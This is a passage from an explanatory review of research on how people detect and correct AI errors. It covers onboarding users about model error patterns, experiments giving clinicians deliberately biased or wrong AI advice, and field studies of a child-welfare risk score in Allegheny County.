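| People with the AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the road images, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without it, the only statistically significant gain over that condition. People and the AI were about equally accurate at this task, so people had a good chance of correcting the AI once they knew when to try.

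It is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. Another group practised with feedback on examples that Domino had selected, but received no descriptions of the regions, and their accuracy was 80.4%. Chance alone would often produce a difference of about the 2.2 points that separated this group from full onboarding, given the standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points. Mozannar and colleagues argue that practice alone does not explain the gain, because practice with feedback did not produce a significant improvement, but a direct comparison of the two groups does not settle this.

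Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. Recommendations without onboarding added about six seconds per question and lowered accuracy by about 5 points, although the drop could be due to chance after correction for multiple tests. Mozannar and colleagues attribute these results to the wide gap between people's accuracy and the AI's, and to GPT-3.5-turbo's convincing explanations for its answers.

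Poor descriptions are another possible cause. A screenshot of the exam task includes a warning that the AI is often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". A user can hardly tell which questions that covers. The warning appears beside a question about which trait a child is likely to inherit from his father. It includes a recommendation to ignore the AI's answer, a gap between the teeth, even though that is clearly the right choice of the four.

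The comparison may also have underestimated the benefit of telling users about errors. Everyone in the study, including those who did not go through onboarding, first read a summary of the AI that listed subgroups where its accuracy was unusual, so the experiment measured only what the lessons added to that summary.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why onboarding had failed on the exam questions. The language model's errors may have been too scattered to form patterns, the automatic method may have described the patterns badly, or the experiment may have measured the wrong thing.

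To judge whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two measures:

coverage = model errors that fit the pattern ÷ all model errors

error ratio = model errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

In the earlier worked example, the subgroup contained 3,000 of the model's 4,900 errors, for a coverage of 61%, and 2,000 correct answers, for an error ratio of 1.5. A pattern with low coverage describes too few errors to be worth remembering, and one with a low error ratio would lead users to distrust many correct answers. A vague pattern such as "complex problems" can have high coverage and still be useless, because it also fits so many cases that the model gets right.

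The right thresholds depend on the use. Stringham and colleagues required an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong on at least a third of the cases, but they note that a lower ratio may justify a warning in medical diagnosis.

In the health questions from MMLU, two subjects met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 36.7% of its errors. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, five skills met it and accounted for 37.6% of the model's errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. These figures leave out one skill with an accuracy of 0%, which the researchers treated as an outlier, although a pattern that extreme would be among the most useful to teach users.

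Users of GPT-4o would have had only one pattern to learn, but that pattern accounted for just over a tenth of the model's errors. A better model may therefore be harder to supervise with simple warnings if its remaining errors are more scattered or follow patterns that the labels do not capture. Developers have since replaced all the models in this study with much more capable ones, so the patterns it found are out of date.

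Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns. A language model compared the methods' descriptions with the known ones and scored the best match from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant the description was partly right but missed significant details. The method from the onboarding study never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of patterns. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 in its basic form.

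A weak match can mislead users. One known pattern was multiplying and dividing fractions, but one method described problems with complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", and scored 2. A user who relied on that description would distrust the model on the wrong problems. The scores also do not count false patterns that a method produces alongside the real ones, which were common with the photographs in the earlier study by Johnson and colleagues.

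### Teaching people to predict failures

In the last part of the study, Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people the same automatically generated descriptions that had not helped in the onboarding experiment. Before and after learning them, participants said for each of the same 20 exam questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They did not have to answer the questions themselves.

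Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average improvement was a little under one standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.88), a result that chance alone would very rarely produce. Scores rose by 20 percentage points for participants without a graduate-level background in computer science and by 11 for those with one. Other personal differences may matter too. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) list familiarity and "need for cognition", a person's liking for effortful thought, among the factors that can influence how well people and AI work together.

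The average conceals large differences between subjects.

| Type of question | Correct judgements before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fit no taught description | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants did better on most subjects that the descriptions named. They did worse on four subjects that the descriptions didn't mention, apparently because they applied the descriptions too broadly. They had learned that the AI did well on questions related to sociology, and many seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before teaching and only three times afterwards. They had also learned that the AI often failed at quantitative calculations,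 and seem to have applied this to machine learning and statistics.

These two mistakes would cause different harms. Someone who applies a warning too broadly rejects correct answers, as in the worked example, while someone who applies a reassurance too broadly accepts answers they had previously doubted. A hospital that tells staff where a model is reliable needs to define that subgroup as carefully as one where the model is weak.

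The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers added five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognise this. Participants could not do so before they had learned the descriptions, so their score on these questions started at 0%. If five of each person's 20 questions were of this kind, the rise to 63% on them would alone have added about 16 points to the average score. Much of the measured gain could therefore come from learning when the descriptions did not apply, which is useful but different from foreseeing the model's errors.

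The study had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without any teaching. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with six online workers produced only two sets of responses they trusted. The pilot is a reason for caution about the other experiments in this section, which relied on online workers, although they used checks to exclude careless participants.

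### Foreseeing errors and making better decisions

The same descriptions therefore appeared to fail when Mozannar and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's final answers, but to succeed when Stringham and colleagues measured whether people knew when to use the AI. Stringham and colleagues argue that final accuracy is the wrong test of teaching. A person may rightly distrust the AI on a question and still answer incorrectly, because they do not know the answer either. They then get the same score for final accuracy as someone who did not notice the AI's error.

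The figures from the exam task support this argument. People working alone were wrong on 47.2% of the questions and right on 52.8%, an error ratio of 0.89. They should answer a question themselves only where the model's error ratio is higher than their own. A pattern counts as worth teaching if the model's error ratio on it is at least 0.5, but at that threshold the model is wrong on only a third of the questions. If people are wrong on nearly half of them, following the lesson perfectly would add errors. People's accuracy probably varied by subject, so some patterns may still have been worth acting on.

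The same calculation also gives a reason not to judge teaching only by how well users predict a model's errors. Users could learn to predict those errors very well and make worse decisions as a result. Patients benefit only if decisions improve, and a threshold that leaves out the users' own error rate cannot show whether they will improve.

Predicting that a model will err is also easier than rejecting its wrong answer. In the foresight test, people only had to say whether they would use the AI, whereas in the onboarding experiment they had to reject a specific answer that came with a plausible explanation. Someone who says they would not use a model for statistics may still accept its answer after reading it, particularly when short of time. Neither experiment measured both judgements in the same people, so nobody knows how often those who predicted an error would also have rejected the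 wrong answer.

The studies' results differ in large part because people had different options once they distrusted the model. In the assembly-line game, they could press a button and get the right answer, so learning the pattern was enough to improve their decisions. In the bird task, the description named the species that the AI confused, which narrowed the choice to two. On the exam questions, people had only their own knowledge, which was worse than the model's on average. A clinician who can order another test or ask a specialist has more help than the people answering exam questions, but no guarantee of the right answer.

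Researchers have no agreed way to measure what users understand about a model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review of how people and AI systems form a common understanding of their work, says it is unclear how to quantify shared mental models. To test a warning about a frozen model, though, an experiment can record whether users expect an error on each case, whether they override the model, and whether their final decision is right. Counting these separately inside and outside the subgroup the warning describes would also show whether users had applied it too widely.

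The combination of results would indicate what to change. If users do not expect the errors, they need a clearer description of them or software that marks the cases where they occur. If users expect the errors but still follow the model, it may be presenting its answers too persuasively. If they override the model and are wrong just as often, they need a better source of answers, and rewriting the warning will not help.

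## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

A hospital can warn staff about an error pattern only after someone has found it. Until then, staff have to catch the model's mistakes with more general help, such as an explanation of each output or a course on the limits of AI. To test whether such help is enough, researchers have deliberately shown people wrong advice. In some experiments, the advice was wrong about the same kind of case each time, like a frozen model's systematic errors. In others, the wrong answers had no feature in common, so the results provide some evidence about automation bias but little about whether people notice a pattern.

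### A biased model with heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe difficulty in breathing. They worked from vignettes, written cases that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged three possible causes separately: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

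Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI and then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six had predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model had learned to estimate a patient's age, but the researchers presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. It gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over.

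About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, an overlay on the X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. In an example from the accurate model, the heatmap marked relevant parts of the lung. In one from the age model, it marked bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

| Predictions shown | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from the 73.0% without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
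|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each participant made nine judgements with the biased model, so the drop in accuracy without heatmaps amounts to about one extra wrong judgement per person. The Hospitalist reports that most of this drop came from diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. In practice, a clinician might give antibiotics to an 80-year-old with heart failure because the model wrongly scored pneumonia as likely.

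Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could easily be due to chance. They did not fully undo the damage, but the experiment does not rule out that they undid more than half of it.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the heatmaps were obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model. But a heatmap marks a place on the image without explaining why. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is responding to something other than the lungs, conclude that its score is worthless for this patient, and then make the diagnosis alone. Two-thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so many had no reason to look for this kind of mistake. Specialists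 who read X-rays all day might have interpreted the heatmaps better.

Several of the same researchers used similar cases in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the experiment on withholding predictions mentioned earlier. The model's errors in that experiment did not come from a planted bias. On cases the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing its prediction. They chose correctly 55% of the time when the software replaced the prediction with a message that the model deferred to them.

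The remaining gap of seven points could be due to chance, but the change in the type of error probably is not. With the wrong predictions hidden, clinicians gave unnecessary treatments about as often as they did without AI. But they missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not. The simulations of auditor models and deferral rules did not account for this reaction.

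### Errors that outlast the advice

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a simpler task to test whether people keep making a model's mistakes when they no longer have its advice. Psychology students and online workers looked at images of invented tissue samples. Each image contained 2,500 cells in two colours, in proportions from 80/20 to 20/80, and a sample was positive for a made-up disease if most of its cells were one particular colour. Participants practised until they could apply the rule.

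In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, and half the students saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI above each one. The recommendation was right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten with a 40/60 split. None of those ten appeared among the first ten images, so that participants would have some trust in the AI before it failed. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Hardly anyone in either group made a mistake on the other samples.

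The second and third experiments each had about 200 online workers and added a second phase. The table shows the error rates on the 40/60 samples.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off, at about three to five times the rate of people who had not used it. About half of the error disappeared in one experiment and almost none in the other, so it is uncertain how much persists.

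The mistake also spread to samples on which the AI had never given advice. The phases without AI included five samples split 50/50, for which the rule gives no answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI put an average of 3.7 of the five in the category that matched its bias, compared with 2.7 among people who had not used it yet. Vicente and Matute consider that people may need time to start examining the samples carefully again, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The 50/50 results fit the second explanation better, because people who were just careless would have no reason to favour one category.

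Two results suggest that competent or alert users can still follow an AI's bad advice. Vicente and Matute expected people who first did the task alone to resist the bad advice, but that group's error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was turned on. Many people also followed the AI although they knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in its recommendations.

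Hospital staff who have long used a model may therefore be worse at catching its errors than their original skill suggests. Working with the AI raised people's own error rate inside the model's error region, which increases the covariance in the earlier equation for shared errors. Replacing the model would not immediately remove these errors. However, the participants were not clinicians, and they completed the phases in a single session, so the experiments do not show whether such habits last for minutes or weeks.

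### Explanations of single recommendations

An explanation might help more when a recommendation is obviously dangerous. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with 19 intensive care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. Each doctor examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, then chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor could change the doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

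Each doctor saw six patients. For two of them, the recommendation was an extreme overdose or underdose. The four explanations were:

- a statement of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives;
- the predicted effect of the dose on the patient's risk of death;
- the five pieces of patient data with the most influence on the recommendation;
- the three past cases that had influenced it most.

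Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe. They averaged 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per scenario, compared with 704 when the advice was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but the study of 19 people was too small to confirm this difference.

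The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluid, the differences were about the same, at 155 millilitres per hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that the explanations led doctors to reject bad advice. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

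This was a weaker test of explanations than the heatmap experiment, because each patient's explanation was the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so it could not help doctors tell them apart. The experiment is better evidence of which errors doctors catch unaided. An extreme dose conflicts with what an intensive care doctor already knows, but a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia in a breathless 80-year-old is plausible. Systematic errors that survive in a deployed model are likely to be plausible, because staff would soon report obvious ones.

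Language models can explain their answers in words, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge more easily than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers added no errors to GPT-4's output and did not correct its mistakes.

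| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right from those in which it was wrong too.

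Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. The figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They outperformed that group at least partly because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its advice more accurate. They were also more likely to accept a correct diagnosis that came with a flawed explanation.

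The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The advantage was not statistically significant in another analysis, which was limited to cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. The error figures also come from few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 with step-by-step reasoning and on five with a single diagnosis.

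When GPT-4 listed a wrong diagnosis first, radiologists who saw the list usually ended up with that diagnosis, even though a list seems to suit doctors' training to consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can seem complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth.

Evidence from haematology is less favourable to step-by-step reasoning. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit. Adding the model's reasoning did not restore it, and fluent reasoning can be as persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right.

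### General training

Doctors could also learn about the weaknesses of language models before using one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources.

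Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

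If these averages cover all six cases, as the design suggests, they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the cases came with good advice in both groups. A loss of 14 points across all six would mean an average loss of about 28 points on the three cases with errors, provided the bad advice did not affect the other three.

Doctors in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training, but without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points measure the difference between good and bad advice. The loss compared with working alone could be smaller, since good advice probably improved the other group's performance.

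General training may fail here because it does not help a doctor decide about a particular patient. A doctor who has learned that language models sometimes make convincing mistakes must still assess six recommendations, with no reason to suspect one more than another. Checking them all thoroughly takes time, and distrusting them all would mean rejecting the good ones too.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with doctors trained in AI. Its 72 participants assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers had calculated the ratings and colours by averaging the assessments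 of three language models from different families. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light is the more likely cause, since only it distinguished good recommendations from bad ones. It may work less well outside the trial, because the researchers inserted these errors deliberately, and a second model can probably spot an inserted error more easily than one it would have made itself. Models from different families often make the same mistakes, as the section on theory described, and the light could be green for those.

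### Repeated errors and single wrong answers

The experiments differ both in what users learned about the advice and in whether its errors formed a pattern.

| Experiment | What users received besides the advice | Errors in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Nothing, or a heatmap for each prediction | Repeated: the model followed a biased rule |
| Vicente and Matute | Nothing | Repeated: always wrong on one type of sample |
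| Nagendran and colleagues | Four explanations of each recommendation | Single: two extreme recommendations |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Little or nothing, a justified list, or step-by-step reasoning | Single: GPT-4's own mistakes |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | General training beforehand | Single: inserted into three of six cases |

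Only the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Vicente and Matute bear directly on a frozen model's systematic errors. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had little opportunity to discover the pattern, because they saw only six predictions, three of them biased. Someone who noticed an odd pneumonia score for one elderly patient might not have seen another elderly patient. The experiment therefore tested whether an explanation can expose a bias within a few cases, not whether doctors would learn to recognize it over time.

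Vicente and Matute's participants saw the same mistake ten times, and it depended on a feature that was visible in every image. In both experiments that tracked errors over time, participants made more errors in the second half of the AI phase than in the first. Players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, by contrast, got better at handling a repeated error, probably because they saw the result of every decision. Vicente and Matute's participants could find out whether they were right only by checking the sample themselves, and they seem to have checked less as they got used to the AI.

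The researchers in these experiments never told a group of clinicians what the pattern was. A behaviour description for the age model could have been a single sentence: "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over." Doctors could have applied this warning easily, without interpreting a heatmap, because a patient's age is on the chart. The failure of heatmaps is therefore no evidence of whether a plain warning would work. In the experiments on behaviour descriptions, online workers often did not benefit from them.

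### Objections to the experiments

Most of these experiments gave wrong advice far more often than a well-tested product should, and in several of them half of the predictions were biased or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade only 20% of the time, compared with 80% when it was right. For the most experienced, the figures were 46% and 82%. The review warns against applying these results directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

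A high rate of wrong advice affects the average result, but the harm to the patients concerned is a separate matter. Suppose that the effects Jabbour and colleagues measured without heatmaps stay the same at any rate of wrong advice. If a fraction *b* of patients receive biased predictions, the average change in accuracy is:

2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b* percentage points

The average change in accuracy is zero when *b*, the share of patients who receive biased predictions, is about 20%. If *b* is only 5%, average accuracy rises by 2.2 points, although it falls by 11.3 points for the patients in that 5%. A hospital that looked only at the average would consider the model a success.

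However, people might follow a wrong prediction even more readily when nearly all the others are right, because frequent errors give them more chances to become suspicious. Vicente and Matute gave no wrong recommendations at the start for this reason, and Dratsch and colleagues did much the same.

Another objection is that clinicians may respond differently to a vignette than to a real patient. Participants in a web survey know that nobody will be harmed if they are wrong, and they cannot return to the bedside an hour later or ask a colleague. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* acknowledges that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate in real practice. But they also have less time. AuntMinnie reports that Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors, in an editorial published with Jabbour and colleagues' study, argued that time pressure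 is likely to make errors from automation bias worse. The two pressures work in opposite directions, and the experiments cannot show which is stronger.

Researchers still use artificial cases because it would be unethical to give doctors advice known to be wrong about real patients. Nagendran and colleagues add that experiments in a real ward are almost impossible to standardise because of the features a simulation lacks, such as co-workers and a patient whose condition changes. Vicente and Matute defend their invented disease on the grounds that prior expertise could not influence the results, and that the low error rate of people without the AI proved the mistakes were easy to see.

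Participants in these experiments had no time to learn, which is the most important objection for frozen models. A doctor who uses the same model for a year might see hundreds of its errors, while these participants saw between two and about 12. A little evidence suggests that experience helps. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 78 of the 259 clinicians had used decision-support software before. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 9 percentage points, and hiding the predictions restored it fully. The other clinicians lost 12 points and recovered only 3 of them when the predictions were hidden. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians.

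People do not necessarily learn more by using a model more. Vicente and Matute's participants became less careful with practice, and if a model wrongly predicts pneumonia in an elderly patient, a doctor who never finds out will count the prediction as correct. Outside the laboratory, some workers have overridden faulty scores. They may have had information about the case that the score left out, and vignettes rarely provide such information.

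## Field studies of users working with faulty scores and advice

Researchers cannot ethically plant wrong advice in real cases, so evidence on whether users compensate for a tool's errors at work comes from accidents and from studies of tools in ordinary use. The most informative accident happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a computing fault gave workers wrong risk scores for some of the families they assessed.

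### A glitch in a child-welfare score

People call the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call worker either screens the report in, which sends a social worker to the family, or screens it out. The worker knows what the caller said and can look up county records on the family, which contain hundreds of data items. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense these records into one number. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how it works:

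1. Two models, trained on reports from 2010 to 2014, make a prediction for each child. One estimates the probability that the county will remove the child from home, and the other the probability of another call to the hotline.
2. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20.
3. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report.
4. If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" screen-in. The worker can still screen it out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

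The glitch affected the data going into the models but left the models unchanged. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a family with a history of welfare cases as if it had none. Analysts could later run the same models on the correct data to calculate the score that the worker should have seen. Most of the scores shown were equal or very close to the correct ones.

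De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in these cases. Workers screened in 66% of the reports shown as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the glitch had wrongly marked that way. Workers were therefore more likely to override a flag when it was false.

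Workers compensated more clearly when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score would have made screening in mandatory, they screened in reports at about the same rate however low the shown score was. When the tool overstated the risk, workers screened in families about as often as other families with the same shown score, except in the highest band.

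The workers screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones, so they had not simply ignored the tool. Among reports whose correct score would have made screening them in mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

In this analysis, a "correct" score is the one the models produce from the right data. That score can still be wrong about a family's risk, so the study does not test whether workers catch errors in the models themselves. The investigations that followed provide a partial check. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others. But the social workers who opened those cases may have shared some of the call workers' assumptions.

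### Compensating without noticing the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The workers could still see the original records, where the family's history was intact. They had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records, and they were free to contradict the score. The researchers do not attribute the result to a warning about the glitch, and they could not vary these conditions to test which ones mattered.

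Workers could have compensated for the errors without suspecting them. Suppose the tool showed a score of 13 for two families, but one had a long history of neglect reports that the tool received as zero. A worker who opened that family's records would be more inclined to send an investigator, whatever she thought of the score. The gap between 60% and 30% is therefore good evidence that workers used other information, but weak evidence that they recognised faulty scores. The comparisons also pool 17 months of decisions, so they do not show whether workers gradually learned which families the tool scored wrongly.

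Independent access to the raw information was probably essential. If the workers' screens had shown only the data the tool received, the workers would have seen the same false zeros. Such access exposes input faults because people can see information that the model did not receive. It helps less when the model receives the right data but produces the wrong output. The doctors who used the US risk score could consult their patients' records, yet they corrected little of its bias.

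The benefit of experience may also fade as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than senior workers' decisions did. The senior workers had made such decisions before the agency had the tool. Following the score closely can do harm when the score is wrong. Child-welfare hotlines have high staff turnover, so an agency may lose the people best able to work without the score.

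When users can override a tool, their own biases can also affect decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations based on low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for White ones. These overrides contributed to a wider racial gap after the tool's introduction.

### Did the workers offset racial disparities?

Later research examined a possible bias in the Allegheny tool that would remain even if its data were correct. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as faulty identification numbers for children, and supplied a new dataset. The table shows the share of children screened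 in, according to the re-analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

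The researchers conclude that workers reduced the tool's disparities, whether or not they meant to, according to GroupLens' summary of the research (2022). In the summary, one worker describes disregarding a parent's prison term from ten years earlier because the worker considered it irrelevant to the present situation.

The conclusion depends on the comparison with a tool acting alone, which the county never allowed. The gap hardly changed from before the workers had the tool. The hypothetical rule would also have screened in 58% of all children, considerably more than the workers did, which probably accounts for some of its larger gap. Stapleton and colleagues also used corrected scores, so their figures do not show how workers responded to the faulty scores they saw.

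The new data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it. The tool's accuracy fell from 51.0% in the original analysis to 48.4% in the re-analysis, while the workers' rose from 46.5% to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also question the accuracy measure, which is based on the outcomes the tool predicts. An investigation can itself affect whether a child is later removed from home, and workers are not only trying to predict removal when they make decisions.

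### A randomised trial of a similar score

A trial in another US county provides better evidence about the benefit of combining workers with a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of child-welfare workers could consult a score for a reported family, with a sample of 4,681. The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams of about five discussed each report and could ignore the score. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

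Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports. The reduction did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the current allegation and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. They relied on statistical modelling for this estimate because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the score decide.

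Grimon and Mills argue that workers could improve on the score because they had information it lacked and understood what went into it. They contrast this with settings where people's overrides have made decisions worse. The trial supports giving users information the model lacks, but it does not measure how well they correct a recurring error, because nobody had identified a group of families for whom the score was systematically wrong.

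### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a one-year internship. The assistant, AI Consult, checks the notes as the clinician enters them. It shows a green light if it detects no problem, a yellow light for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but still makes every decision.

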